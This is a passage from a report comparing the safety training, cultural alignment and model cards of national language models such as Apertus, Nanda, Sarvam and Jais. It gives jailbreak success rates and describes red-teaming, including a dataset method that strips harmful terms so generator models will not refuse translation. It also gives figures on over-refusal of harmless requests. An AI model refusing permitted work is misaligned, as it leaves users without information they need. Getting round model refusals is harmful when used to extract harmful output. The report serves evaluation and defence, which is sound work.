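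The Nanda models were tested with a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before each conversation. Without it, the larger model still scored 93.0% in Hindi, so most of its safety comes from the weights, and a deployer who replaces the prompt loses little of it.

Sarvam AI describes its safety training in a single paragraph. The company drew up a taxonomy of standard and India-specific risks. It also wrote an internal model specification describing how the model should behave, based on the published "constitutions" of leading developers. It then used automated red-teaming to find prompts that made the model fail, including jailbreaks, paired them with safe responses that followed its policy, and trained the model on the pairs.

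This design is better than the other two in one respect, because prompts that defeat the actual model show its weaknesses, while a fixed list of attacks may include many that it already resists. But the company gives no dataset size or safety results, either there or in its model card, and it has not published the specification, so outsiders can't tell how much India-specific data there was or whether the training worked.

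After the safety training, Sarvam AI put its models through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and learns from the ones that score well. The scoring criteria it lists include correctness, formatting and following instructions, but not safety. The company also left out a common penalty that keeps a model close to its earlier version. This stage could have weakened the models' refusals, but only a test afterward would show whether it did.

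| Model | Where the prompts came from | Safety examples | Safe responses in the target language | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sherkala-Chat | Expert seeds, annotators, eight attack methods | 200,000 Kazakh, 100,000 English; only a sample used | 91.9% | Koto and colleagues |
| Nanda | The same, with a Hindi taxonomy | 200,000; 20,000 used | 88.0% (10B), 94.8% (87B) | Singh and colleagues |
| Sarvam 30B and 105B | Risk taxonomy, automated red-teaming | Not stated | Not stated | Sarvam AI |

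The Kazakh and Hindi percentages come from different tests and are not comparable.

### MSafeTemp: local safety data without a large team

Few developers can pay for five experts and twenty annotators. In October 2026, Neuwinger and colleagues at ETH Zurich, one of the institutions that developed Apertus, released MSafeTemp, a dataset they built almost entirely with language models. To keep models from refusing to translate harmful text, their method removes the harmful part first.

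Take the question "How do I get heroin through customs?" The procedure would go roughly as follows:

1. **Remove the harmful terms.** A language model (Google's Gemma 4) replaces "heroin" with a slot labelled "illicit substance". What remains is a harmless template. A judge model checks that it still makes sense.
2. **Translate the template.** The generator has no reason to refuse, because there is nothing dangerous left in the sentence. A judge checks the translation and the position of the slot. The generator also adds two paraphrases, so each question has three templates per language.
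3. **Refill the slot.** The generator fills each template with up to five harmful terms in the target language. In a separate step it looks for local ones, using a "cultural card" that lists groups, organisations and events relevant to speakers of that language. Where no local term fits, it adds none.
4. **Make a harmless twin.** The generator fills the same slot with something innocent, such as chocolate. The twin has the form of the harmful question but deserves an answer.
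5. **Check the result.** The judge, an OpenAI open-weight model from a different family than the generator, tests whether each harmful version is still harmful, each twin is really harmless, and the language is natural.

The team applied this to 2,500 English prompts from the WildGuardMix dataset and produced about 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages. It set aside everything derived from 500 of the originals for testing. It also turned 200 prompts from HarmBench, a standard test of harmful requests, into 216,486 prompts in 60 languages.

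The dataset is less local than these totals suggest. Only 97,120 of the 1.8 million prompts, and 9,463 of the HarmBench ones, contain local terms. The rest are translations with varied terms filled in, and all of them come from 2,700 English questions. The method will find a kind of harm with no English counterpart, such as the misuse of Pancasila, only if it fits an existing template.

Most models resisted the local prompts better than the translated ones, but the local prompts are still useful because they exposed different weaknesses. When only the terms changed and the rest of the wording stayed the same, about 45% of the failures that occurred with just one kind of term occurred with the local terms.

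Neuwinger and colleagues also asked safety experts who were native or fluent speakers to check a sample, collecting 600 judgements in 11 languages. The experts rated the prompts as natural (4.43 out of 5) and culturally fitting (4.46). They agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones, often because a softened or fictional version still seemed harmful. Each language had only one or two raters, too few to show which languages have worse data.

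The over-refusal rates below are probably too high, because they include refusals of twins that were meant to be harmless but that a human expert also considers harmful. Those refusals are arguably correct.

### What a deployer gains and loses from a more cautious model

Neuwinger and colleagues used the HarmBench prompts to test released models, including the 8-billion-parameter Apertus from 2025 and its successor, version 1.5.

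| Test on HarmBench prompts | Apertus 8B (2025) | Apertus 1.5 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, original English | 8.5% | 0.0% |
| Attack success, translated | 10.1% | 1.9% |
| Attack success, with local terms | 12.2% | 1.8% |
| Attack success, local terms and a jailbreak | 31.8% | 24.6% |
| Over-refusal of harmless twins | 10.2% | 25.1% |

Suppose a deployer's users send 1,000 translated harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones that resemble them. The 2025 model would answer about 101 of the harmful requests unsafely and refuse 102 of the harmless ones. Version 1.5 would answer 19 unsafely and refuse 251. Switching to version 1.5 would therefore prevent 82 unsafe answers but refuse 149 more harmless requests, some of which a human expert might also have declined.

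Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on who the users are. A canton that uses Apertus to translate documents will rarely see harmful requests or harmless ones that resemble them, so it should hardly notice. Harmless requests that look harmful would be common for a drug advice service or a history teacher preparing a lesson on an extremist movement, and refusing them could leave someone without information they need. Most everyday requests don't resemble harmful ones, so the overall refusal rate in ordinary use should be far below 25%.

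Version 1.5 is much safer against direct harmful requests, but it still fails about a quarter of the time against jailbreaks. This fits the Apertus team's own finding that jailbreaks defeat its refusals far more often than direct requests do. The extra refusals therefore affect ordinary users but hinder determined attackers relatively little.

Neuwinger and colleagues tested both Apertus models as released and ran their own training experiments separately. They don't attribute the improvement in version 1.5 to MSafeTemp.

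Those experiments suggest that the trade-off isn't fixed. The team first fine-tuned models on refusals and helpful answers from MSafeTemp, mixed with general instructions. It then used preference training, which teaches a model to favor better versions of its own responses over worse ones. For Apertus 1.5, the two stages together cut over-refusal on the multilingual HarmBench twins from 23.2% to 6.0%, and attack success from 2.3% to 1.3%. (The starting figures differ slightly from those in the table.) Over-refusal on OR-Bench, a test by other researchers, also fell from 83.2% to 38.4%.

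This lowered the model's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 80.2% to 72.4%, and its general knowledge score from 70.2% to 64.0%. The benefit depended on the starting model. Llama 3.1 8B became much harder to attack, but its over-refusal rate on OR-Bench rose from 4.6% to 24.8%. Still, the gains extended to languages not in the training set, and a deployer with some technical skill could use the public data to retrain a model that refuses too much.

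Some models do well on both measures without this extra training. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B had an attack success rate of 0.4% on the translated HarmBench prompts and refused 3.5% of their harmless twins, though it refused 17.0% of the twins made from WildGuardMix. It is more than three times the size of the Apertus models in the comparison.

### Guard models, and whom they protect

A developer can also leave the main model unchanged and rely on a guard model to screen requests and answers. If the guard model classifies either as unsafe, the service blocks it or sends a standard reply.

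Joshi and colleagues at NVIDIA built CultureGuard to train such a model for languages other than English. They started from an English dataset of prompts and responses labelled safe or unsafe, and processed it in four stages:

1. A language model separated culturally specific examples, such as a joke about one ethnic group, from universal ones, such as a question about how to rob a house.
2. Another model adapted the cultural examples to each target region while they were still in English, changing names, places, festivals and customs. Four models then voted on whether each adapted example was safe.
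3. Google Translate produced versions in eight languages. The team chose it partly because it doesn't refuse harmful text.
4. The team translated each example back into English and dropped it if its safety label had changed. A language model also rated the quality of the translations.

Adding jailbreak examples brought the dataset to 386,661 samples in nine languages, including English. The team used it to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B Instruct into a guard model.

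The multilingual guard model averaged 84.2 out of 100 on a group of multilingual safety tests, on a measure that penalises both missed harms and false alarms. NVIDIA's earlier English-trained guard scored 64.2. Nearly all of the improvement came from adding training data in other languages. A version trained on plain translations scored 81.7, and cultural adaptation raised this by only about one point.

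The gain may be small partly because the team kept an adapted example only if the four models' majority vote matched the label of the English original. This filter removes mistakes, but it also removes examples whose correct label depends on culture, such as a remark that is innocent in the United States and a serious insult in India. A culturally aware guard most needs to learn from those examples. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed list of harms may miss some that are specific to one culture. The Indonesian approach of starting from local harms is slower but avoids this problem.

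The guard also worked about as well in languages it had not been trained on, and the team says it effectively supports more than 20 languages. Kazakh was not among the languages tested, so anyone deploying Sherkala-Chat would have to test the guard in Kazakh first.

Guard models have advantages for a careful deployer, who can use the same guard with any model and replace it without changing that model's weights. If the guard blocks too much, the deployer can relax it for one application and keep it strict for another. The main drawback is the extra computing power required, since a guard with 8 billion parameters is as large as Sherkala-Chat itself.

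Trained refusals are part of a model's weights, so anyone who downloads the model gets them automatically and has to make an effort to remove them. A separate guard model works only if the deployer finds it, installs it and keeps it running. A bank or ministry may well do that, but a student building a chatbot over a weekend probably won't, and a fraudster running the model at home has no reason to.

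## Whose culture and values does the model represent?

Deciding what a model should refuse already means taking a side on some local questions, such as whether advocating regional separatism in Indonesia is harmful. Many developers go further and present their models as representing a national or regional culture. That can mean at least three things:

- **Local knowledge.** The model knows facts about the place. Asked about jesa, the Korean rites for dead ancestors, it can describe what families put on the table.
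- **Local sensitivity.** The model notices what would offend or hurt people there, and doesn't turn someone's account of the rites into a joke.
- **Local values.** The model's advice reflects what people there care about. Asked whether a daughter-in-law may skip the rites for a business trip, it weighs family duty against independence roughly as Koreans would.

A model can manage one of these without the others. A well-read foreigner, for example, might know every detail of the rites and still give advice that most Koreans would find cold. Local values are the hardest to identify, because Koreans disagree about the business trip.

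### What developers claim

Jensen Huang heads the chip maker NVIDIA, which sells the hardware that governments need for sovereign AI. He made the most sweeping claim at a government summit in 2024, where he said that sovereign AI "codifies your culture, your society's intelligence, your common sense, your history" (quoted in Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*).

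Developers themselves usually make narrower claims. Chae and colleagues report that Singapore's SEA-LION project claims to embed Southeast Asian cultural knowledge. Sarvam AI and the Nanda team claim a form of local sensitivity, since their safety data covers risks and prejudices specific to India.

The Apertus team describes its model's guiding principles as "rooted in Switzerland's constitutional values". Andrea-Emilio Rizzoli, who directs an AI institute in Italian-speaking Switzerland, says the project wanted "answers that align with the principles of Swiss democracy", according to USI's *Apertus*. The release statement, EPFL's *Apertus*, also stresses that the model includes Swiss German and Romansh, which other models underrepresent. But that is a claim about language, and a model can write good Romansh without any of the three kinds of cultural representation.

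### The Seoul National University study

Chae and colleagues, at Seoul National University, tested whether national models understand their home countries better. They asked ten models 787 multiple-choice questions in six languages, with 100 to 227 per language. The questions came from citizenship tests, school and civil service exams, online quizzes and existing question sets. The team ran each question five times and averaged the results.

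| Questions in | Home model | Home model's score | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Qwen2-72B (Alibaba) | 85.32% | 81.65% | 45.87% |
| French | Mistral-123B (Mistral AI) | 95.24% | 98.10% | 81.90% |
| Korean | HyperClovaX (Naver) | 71.72% | 87.59% | 37.93% |
| Thai | Typhoon-Llama3-8B (SCBX) | 45.82% | 72.69% | 47.14% |
| Norwegian | Nordic-Llama3-8B (AI Sweden) | 61.39% | 95.05% | 62.38% |

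GPT-4o is the home model for English. In the other languages, a home model led only in Chinese. That result is a little odd, because Alibaba's Qwen2-7B got exactly the same score as Qwen2-72B, which is ten times the size, and larger models normally know more facts. This may be because both were trained on the questions, which come from C-Eval, a public test that Alibaba uses to evaluate its models.

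Local training seems to have helped Naver's HyperClovaX. It had the lowest average of the four large models across the six languages, but in Korean it beat the large Mistral and Alibaba models by more than 14 points. Local training helped less than GPT-4o's greater general ability did.

The Thai and Nordic models show no such benefit. Both come from Llama 3 8B, and neither did better than Llama on questions about its own region. (The differences amount to three questions in Thai and one in Norwegian.)

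The ten models averaged 77.33% in their home languages and 64.95% in the others, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.108). This test is weak evidence either way because it included only ten home-language scores and did not adjust for some languages having harder questions.

The team also asked 15 native speakers, two or three per country, to rate responses from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them. The models had to answer practical questions, such as how a business visitor to Thailand can avoid inappropriate physical contact, and continue a passage from a well-known national novel.

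On the practical questions, Thai raters scored Typhoon above Llama for fluency (3.0 against 1.0) but below it for fit with Thai norms (3.0 against 3.5). Further training on Thai text had apparently improved the model's Thai without teaching it much about Thailand. HyperClovaX did better on fit with local norms. Korean raters put it behind GPT-4o in the practical questions (4.3 against 4.8) but ahead in the story (4.7 against 4.3). Small gaps like these mean little with so few raters and only fair to moderate agreement between them. The gap on the Norwegian practical questions, where GPT-4o scored 5.0 and the Nordic model 1.8, is too large to dismiss.

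In the study's jailbreak test, the Thai and Nordic models proved two to three times as vulnerable as Llama. Chae and colleagues chose ten harmful requests, two on each of five topics, and combined each with 75 jailbreak templates, for 750 attempts per model. The attacks succeeded between 32.2% and 73.6% of the time against models from smaller companies with a mainly domestic market. Ten requests are not many, but these success rates are high enough to suggest that some developers concentrated on local fit and neglected refusals.

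All of these models are now old. The GPT-4o version dates from August 2024, and the team ran its main experiments before December 2024. In the team's supplementary tests, two other models had already passed HyperClovaX on the Korean questions. LG's Exaone 3.5, a newer Korean model with 32 billion parameters, scored 75.19%, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, a foreign model that anyone could download, scored 73.02%.

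The Apertus team found something similar when it tested its own first version on SwitzerlandQA, a set of questions it built about Swiss regional knowledge in English, German, French, Italian and Romansh. In the technical report, *Apertus* (2025), the 70-billion-parameter base model scored 60.2%, well below Meta's Llama 3.1 70B (68.6%) and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B (72.7%), a Chinese model that had the highest score in the comparison. The smaller Apertus model scored 62.1%, a little above Llama 3.1 8B (58.5%) and a little below Qwen2.5-7B (63.9%). If national models have a cultural advantage over strong foreign ones, it probably lies in sensitivity or values.

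### Do newer models answer by local values?

Several studies from 2026 test values directly. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants filled in standard questionnaires about values such as tradition, security and independence. They also chose realistic dilemmas they considered important in their culture, ranked the values at stake, and wrote the answer they would give.

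The team then gave the same tasks to language models, including recent regional ones: LLM-jp-4 and a Swallow model from Japan, EXAONE 4.5 and A.X 4.0 from South Korea, and SEA-LION 4.5 from Singapore. Telling a model which culture to answer for brought its questionnaire answers closer to people's, but a substantial gap remained. A random subset of a country's participants matched the full group much better than any type of model did, including the regional ones. In the open-ended dilemmas, naming the culture did not consistently help.

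People don't apply their values uniformly. Participants' own questionnaire answers predicted which of two values they would put first in a dilemma only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants put conformity above independence on questions of law and rights, but independence far above conformity on personal life choices. A developer who wants to align a model with "Korean values" therefore needs to know what Koreans think in many specific situations, because setting a few general preferences won't be enough.

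The way a question is asked also changes a model's answers. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty models, several of them Russian, on 225 scenarios with two defensible options each. The models' order, for example from more traditional to more secular, stayed fairly stable across roles, topics and languages, but their scores moved by more than 20% of the scale. The study had no human respondents, so its results can show that one model is more secular than another, but not that a Russian model matches Russians' values.

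Switzerland offers an unusually good test because its citizens vote on specific proposals four times a year. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) reports an experiment in which nine models were given the official booklets for 48 federal votes and asked to vote. Models that lean left on abstract questionnaires were more centrist on these proposals. Developers could use the same approach in other countries that have a public record of what people decided.

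Most of these tests measure values or knowledge. The cultural sensitivity scores in XL-SafetyBench, a multilingual safety test, come closer to measuring whether a model recognizes what would cause offense.

### How values enter a model: the Apertus charter

A model's values come from its training text, example answers, the preferences rewarded in later training, and the system prompt. Most developers publish little about any of these. Apertus is the best-documented case, because its team published the principles it wanted the model to follow and described how it trained the model on them.

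The Swiss AI Charter has 11 articles, each with three to nine clauses. Many would suit a chatbot anywhere, such as giving accurate answers, refusing harmful requests and disclosing that it is an AI. Others are recognisably Swiss. Under Article 7, the model should prefer consensus to "winner-take-all outcomes", favour local and decentralised solutions, and encourage gradual change over "abrupt or radical shifts". The preference for gradual change is political, and a campaigner for rapid change could reasonably object to it.

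The project drafted the charter and then surveyed 163 Swiss residents, about 88% of whom passed an attention check. Excluding neutral answers, agreement with the principles averaged 97.3% and was lowest, at 92.6%, for the article on not giving licensed professional advice.

The survey shows that Swiss residents accept the charter, but not that it captures what is distinctive about Swiss values. Respondents judged whole articles, so someone who liked most of Article 7 could not reject the clause about radical shifts. They also did not choose between rival principles, and it is hard to disagree with a principle that calls for clear and accurate answers. When the team asked people to rank the articles, sound facts and reasoning came first by far, while collective decision-making was among the lowest.

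*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a more participatory method. Members of the public voted on chatbot rules contributed by other participants and could add rules they thought were missing. The Swiss project says it also plans to open its charter to wider participation.

For the first version of Apertus, the team separated controversial topics from ordinary ones. A ready-made scoring model rated answers on ordinary topics. For controversial topics, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B was given the whole charter and rated each answer from 1 to 9, and training then favoured the higher-rated answers. The way the Swiss principles applied in each case therefore depended on a Chinese model's interpretation. The charter limits how much that model's own views could affect the ratings, but wording such as "contested partisan positions" leaves a lot to interpretation.

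Version 1.5 uses a different procedure, which Xu and colleagues apply as the last stage of training for the 8-billion-parameter model:

1. The model answers a prompt.
2. A judge, again an Alibaba model, reads the answer and the charter, and writes advice on how the answer could follow the charter more closely.
3. The team adds this advice to the prompt and calculates how likely the model would now be to produce each word of its original answer.
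4. Training moves the model towards those likelihoods when it sees the original prompt alone, so that it behaves more as if it had already received the advice.

The stage uses 8,354 prompts from an English safety dataset and takes two hours. The team also tried letting the model criticise its own answers. The resulting model followed the charter better, winning 73.2% of comparisons, compared with 67.4% with the Alibaba judge, but its mathematics scores fell by about 3%, so the team kept the outside judge.

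The released 70-billion-parameter model skipped this stage because early trials had made the model worse at mathematics. The team later traced the problem to a configuration error. With the error fixed, the stage improved the larger model's charter score by only 2.4%.

The larger model's earlier preference training, which rewarded general qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, had already raised its charter score by 21.3 points. If this general training accounts for most of the improvement, the charter score probably measures mostly good chatbot behavior in general, with a small Swiss component.

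Some of that component is in the recommended system prompt, not the weights. The prompt, which LM Studio's *apertus 2509* includes for people running the model on their own computers, has a section headed "Swiss Context" that tells the model to emphasise consensus-building and federalist principles. Anyone deploying the model can delete it.

Xu and colleagues contrast their approach with that of developers whose principles remain "internal policy". Sarvam AI's specification, for example, is unpublished, so Indian voters can only guess at its rules from the model's answers. Swiss voters who dislike the charter's clause on radical shifts can quote it and ask for a change, although publishing a charter doesn't make its values right or guarantee that the model follows them.

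### When models choose the local content

A developer covering many countries can't easily write a charter for each. *Tiny Aya* (Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cohere Labs, the research arm of the Canadian company Cohere, dealt with this by making regional versions within a family of small open-weight models for 70 languages. The Earth version is strongest in the languages of Africa and West Asia, including Arabic, and the Water version is strongest in those of Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, including Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese.

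The team started from existing prompts, translated many of them, and acknowledged that translated prompts keep an English-centred view of the world. For some of the conversational data, it therefore added a cultural adaptation step, which rewrote prompts with "locally relevant references and examples". The team used either Cohere's own Command A or DeepSeek-V3, from China, for the rewriting, choosing whichever translated better for each language. Those two models and Google's Gemma 3 then wrote candidate answers for part of the data, and Command A combined the best parts.

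Models from Canada, China and the United States therefore chose many of the local references and wrote many of the answers for Arabic or Thai users. Salamanca and colleagues are open about this, and the method is probably the only affordable one for 70 languages. But a model that translates well into Thai won't necessarily choose examples a Thai person would find natural, let alone reflect that person's values. Local researchers could write the categories instead, as they did for the Indonesian safety dataset, but that dataset covers only one country.

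The regions are also broad. Earth's West Asian group puts Arabic alongside Persian, Turkish, Hebrew and Maltese, and counts Arabic as a single language for speakers from Morocco to Oman. Training only on Arabic text may not solve the problem. Chae and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Naous and others that found Western biases even in models trained this way.

Yao and colleagues found that when models played the part of people from a given culture, their answers varied less than real people's and were closer to what participants thought their society expected than to what they personally believed. A regional model trained on such answers may therefore learn a culture's perceived norms more than its people's own beliefs.

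### Respect for local norms, or built-in censorship?

Thailand punishes insults to the king with three to fifteen years in prison, and some countries have laws against blasphemy. A particularly hard question about local values is whether a national model should refuse to write what such laws prohibit.

One reason for refusal is practical, since a Thai company that offers a chatbot, or a student who posts what it writes, could face prosecution. Another is respect. Most developers already train models to refuse racist abuse, which is legal in the United States, because they consider it harmful. If an American company may decide that racial insults are unacceptable, it seems arbitrary to deny Thais or Indonesians the same choice about insults to a king or a prophet.

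Critics answer that restrictions of this kind often protect the powerful, while rules against racist abuse protect people with less power. A law also applies to particular acts and can be argued in court, whereas a refusal trained into a model applies before anyone has said anything, allows no appeal, and affects users abroad who are not subject to the law. Public funding makes this worse, because schools and ministries may adopt the model as standard. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* describes a model that people consult on political questions as "an unelected participant" in public debate. The comparison with censorship is fair if the state has also set limits on what that model may discuss.

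Developers do build in such limits. The Indonesian dataset described earlier classifies insults to local religions as harmful content that a model should refuse to produce, and the safety test for Sherkala-Chat requires answers to match Kazakhstan's official position on some topics.

The Apertus charter is vaguer. It says the model should refuse requests involving "illegal activity" but doesn't specify whose law applies. Under another clause, the model should distinguish defending fundamental rights from taking partisan positions. A request to criticise the Thai king could fall under either clause.

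Users can't always tell whether a model is withholding an answer or malfunctioning. In the tests by Didenko and colleagues, three Russian models (Alice AI LLM, YandexGPT and YandexGPT-Lite) each gave no usable answer to 11 of the 225 English scenarios in any of 30 attempts. Across all the models, very few unusable responses were explicit refusals. Most were blank or unreadable text, which could result from either a filter or a malfunction.

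Much of the disagreement depends on what the model refuses to do. A Thai user loses little if it won't compose an insult to the king. But refusing to explain the law, summarise a court case or set out the arguments for reform would keep people from understanding their own country, and the case for respecting local norms doesn't obviously justify that. The Indonesian dataset presents several interpretations of disputed history, which is a sensible approach here too.

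Where the developer puts the restriction also matters. A filter or system prompt applies only to one service in one country, and a deployer can remove it when the law changes or for a user such as a historian. A refusal trained into the weights is in every copy of the model, and ordinary users of a school or government chatbot can't remove it. The service is therefore usually the better place to restrict speech that is illegal in one country but legal in most others. A developer that does train the restriction into the weights should at least publish the rule.

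### Who is left out within a country

National averages hide a lot of disagreement within countries. Yao and colleagues compared people by age, gender, region and ethnicity. On the main values questionnaire, the average difference between groups within a country was 0.306, not far below the 0.354 between countries. A model that reflects "Japanese values" may therefore represent some Japanese people's values little better than a Korean model would.

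Models tend to represent the same groups poorly. When they role-played members of a culture, their responses were closer to those of adults aged 18 to 44 than to those of older people. In Singapore, their responses matched the Chinese, Indian and Malay communities better than smaller groups such as Eurasians. Describing the person's background in the prompt did not remove the imbalance.

Religious minorities are at particular risk. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) reports that, on religious values, models' answers leaned the same way as most people's but appeared to exaggerate how much people agreed. Such a model would present the majority's religion as more universal than it is. The study by Yao and colleagues is not well suited to detecting this, because it recorded participants' religion but did not balance the sample by it.

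Dialects and minority languages raise a more basic problem, because a model can't represent people whose language it barely handles. Apertus handles Romansh and Swiss German relatively well. Tiny Aya covers no Indigenous language of the Americas. Salamanca and colleagues give this as one reason for not making a version for that region, along with the fact that most of their data and tools don't distinguish well between regional varieties, such as the Portuguese of Brazil and Portugal. The Amália team tried to solve that problem for Portugal, but this family of models has no equivalent for speakers of Quechua or Guaraní.

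The choice of participants can also leave people out. The Apertus team recruited survey respondents through an online platform and a university laboratory in Zurich, which are convenient but unlikely to reach many elderly Romansh speakers.

### Did communities agree to the use of their texts?

Language-specific models are trained on text by people who mostly never expected it to be used that way. For a language with few speakers, much of the online text may come from a handful of newspapers, churches, schools and enthusiasts.

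Apertus again has the clearest policy. Website owners can publish instructions for automated crawlers to stay away, but many did so only after AI companies had begun collecting text and copies were already in public archives. The Apertus team applied these instructions retroactively by removing the sites from older collections. It also removed personal information, used only permissively licensed sources, and trained the model in a way that makes it less likely to repeat texts word for word. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists respect for data ownership among the project's reasons for training from scratch.

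A developer that adapts a foreign model can't do the same, because the base model has already learned from its original data, which the developer often can't inspect. Developers that train from scratch don't always say clearly what data they used, either. Salamanca and colleagues describe Tiny Aya's pretraining text as coming from "public and proprietary sources", which is too vague for a Zulu or Khmer writer to check whether their work is in it. Chae and colleagues note that most of the national models they studied have undisclosed training data.

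Even the Apertus policy falls short of consent. It assumes permission unless the website's owner objects, and the owner may not have written the content. Someone who posted family stories in Romansh on a newspaper's site has no say if the newspaper does nothing. The policy also gives language communities no collective say, for example over recordings of rituals that members consider private but that a visitor put online under a free licence.

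Asking whole communities would be difficult because it is often unclear who could speak for them. A strict requirement to ask might also leave the smallest languages with no model, which many of their speakers would regret. But a developer working on one language with a few major publishers and cultural organisations could ask those directly. This would be much easier for Romansh or Kazakh than for English, and it would give a national model a claim to represent its community that a foreign competitor could not easily match.

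## What do model cards tell users about the remaining risks?

The model card is often the only explanation a developer gives to people who download its model. It is therefore the natural place to describe the residual risk, the risk that remains after the developer applies its safeguards.

Mitchell and colleagues proposed the idea in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). Their card has nine sections:

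- model details, such as the developer, version and licence
- intended use, including uses that are out of scope
- factors, meaning the groups of people or the conditions for which the model's performance may differ
- metrics
- evaluation data
- training data
- quantitative analyses, with results broken down by the factors above
- ethical considerations
- caveats and recommendations

Breaking down a model card's results by group matters because a model can do well on average and still fail one group of people. For a language model, the obvious factors are language and dialect. An Indonesian model's card with this breakdown would give separate safety results for standard Indonesian, colloquial Indonesian and Javanese.

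Developers decide how much to write in a model card. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024) examined 32,111 cards on Hugging Face and found that developers filled in the training section most consistently, and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. Many of the cards are for small experimental models, so the audit is only a rough guide to what a national project would publish.

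Outside pressure doesn't necessarily lead developers to disclose risks. *Jais*, an entry in the OSAI Index, an independent index of open models, includes the criterion for a good model card, which is comprehensive information on architecture, training, fine-tuning and evaluation. A developer could meet that criterion without mentioning any risks.

### Eight cards from five countries

The eight cards compared below come from companies, universities and public institutes in different regions. Most belong to well-funded national projects, so smaller developers' cards may well be worse. Developers can rewrite a card at any time, so the dates given are for the versions compared.

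- **India:** Sarvam AI's card for Sarvam-105B (2 May 2026).
- **Japan:** the Swallow team's *Qwen3 Swallow 32B RL v0.2* (2026) (30 April 2026); a medical model from the same project, tokyotech-llm's *Medical-Qwen3-Swallow-8B* (24 June 2026); and the card for LLM-jp-4 8B Instruct by LLM-jp, a project of the National Institute of Informatics (27 June 2026).
- **South Korea:** LG AI Research's *K-EXAONE-2.0-750B-A37B* (25 August 2026).
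- **United Arab Emirates:** Inception's *Jais-2*, for an Arabic model with 70 billion parameters (7 March 2026), and Inception's *Jais-2-8B-Chat*, for a smaller one (19 August 2026).
- **Switzerland:** Swiss AI's *Apertus-v1.5-8B* (24 July 2026).

| Model | Intended and forbidden uses | Safety training | Languages of safety tests | Safety results | Known failures | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
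| Sarvam-105B | None | None | None | None | None | None |
| Qwen3 Swallow 32B | Two unsupported features; nothing forbidden | Warning that there was none | None | None | None on safety | Email |
| Medical Qwen3 Swallow 8B | Research; no replacing of medical judgement | None | None | None | Unsafe recommendations, unsupported clinical claims | None |
| LLM-jp-4 8B Instruct | None | Warning that there was none | Japanese | For related models only | None | Email |
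| K-EXAONE 2.0 | Malicious use forbidden | Filtering of training data | Not stated | 99.8 and 89.5 on two tests | General list | Email |
| Jais 2 70B | Long lists of both | None | Arabic | "Harmlessness" of 80.53 | None | None |
| Jais 2 8B | The same lists | None | Arabic | "Harmlessness" of 68.88 | None | None |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Assistive use; separate use policy | Link to the charter | Not stated | Tests named, no results | General paragraph | Email and web page |

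"None" means only that the card has nothing on the subject. The developer may still have done the work.

No card in the table gives an over-refusal rate or breaks its safety results down by language, although every model handles at least two languages. The two most popular models, LLM-jp-4 8B Instruct (25,930 downloads in a month) and Sarvam-105B, have no safety results of their own on their cards.

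Half of the cards list no contact for reporting a problem. Hugging Face gives most models a public discussion page, but that is a poor place to describe a working jailbreak.

### Sarvam-105B: benchmarks and code

The Sarvam-105B model card has no section on limitations, safety or unsuitable uses. It compares the model with three competitors on 15 benchmarks, gives the exact settings for each test in footnotes, and includes code for running the model with three different programs.

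The benchmarks in Sarvam AI's model card cover mathematics, programming, general knowledge, writing and web search. Sarvam AI claims state-of-the-art performance in 22 Indian languages for a model of this size, but the card has no results from Indian-language tests. A hospital in Chennai therefore can't learn from the card how good the model's Tamil is or whether it refuses harmful requests in Tamil.

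One sample prompt in the code is the question of which country won the FIFA World Cup in 2012, when no World Cup was held. The card doesn't include the model's answer, so it doesn't show users whether the model corrects the false assumption or invents a winner.

The card links to the company's blog post about its safety training but doesn't mention the training itself. Someone who reads only the card could reasonably assume there was none, so the omission may be unhelpful to users and unfairly hurt the model's reputation. The company could fix this in a few minutes by copying the paragraph from the blog post.

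### Swallow and LLM-jp: a standard warning

The card for an earlier Japanese model, the Swallow team's *Llama 3.1 Swallow* (2024), has a one-sentence section on risks. It says that the models are at an early stage and that the team has not tuned them to match "human intent and safety considerations". The February 2026 release has a different base model and a redesigned training method, but its card repeats this sentence word for word. LLM-jp's card has a nearly identical sentence.

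Even this limited disclosure is useful, because a deployer who reads it knows not to rely on the model's refusals and to add safeguards before letting the public use the model.

But it's hard to know what the warning means for a particular model. The 2024 card covers a version that the Swallow team built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests. The warning is accurate about the team's own work, but that version may have kept some of Meta's refusals, just as the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 Swallow may have kept some of Alibaba's. The Swallow models built from base models had few or no refusals to keep. Trying even a hundred harmful Japanese prompts on each version would give a deployer choosing between them a rough idea of how much they differ.

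The Swallow team writes much more precise warnings about performance. The same card notes that the model was not specifically trained to use outside tools and that users cannot turn off its reasoning. Three days after the release, the team withdrew one set of compressed versions because their performance had dropped significantly, and told users which ones to download instead.

The general lack of safety information is a little surprising because, according to the Swallow team's project page, one of the funders was a Japanese government programme for "securing AI safety". The page describes the model's performance and training at length but has no section on safety. The programme may have produced safety work elsewhere.

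The project's medical model has a far more useful warning. tokyotech-llm warns that nobody has validated it as a medical device, that its answers may include unsafe recommendations or unsupported clinical claims, and that clinical use requires careful human review. The card also gives accuracy on eight sets of medical questions. On one, IgakuQA, the model was right 70.9% of the time, up from 65.9% for the general model it came from. A hospital can infer that the model would get about three in ten such questions wrong, but not how many of those answers would be dangerous.

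LLM-jp's card contradicts itself about preference training. One passage says that this model had supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) but no preference training, unlike the "thinking" versions, which had both. A later passage describes preference training as part of how the team made the model. The card then warns that the models have not been tuned for safety.

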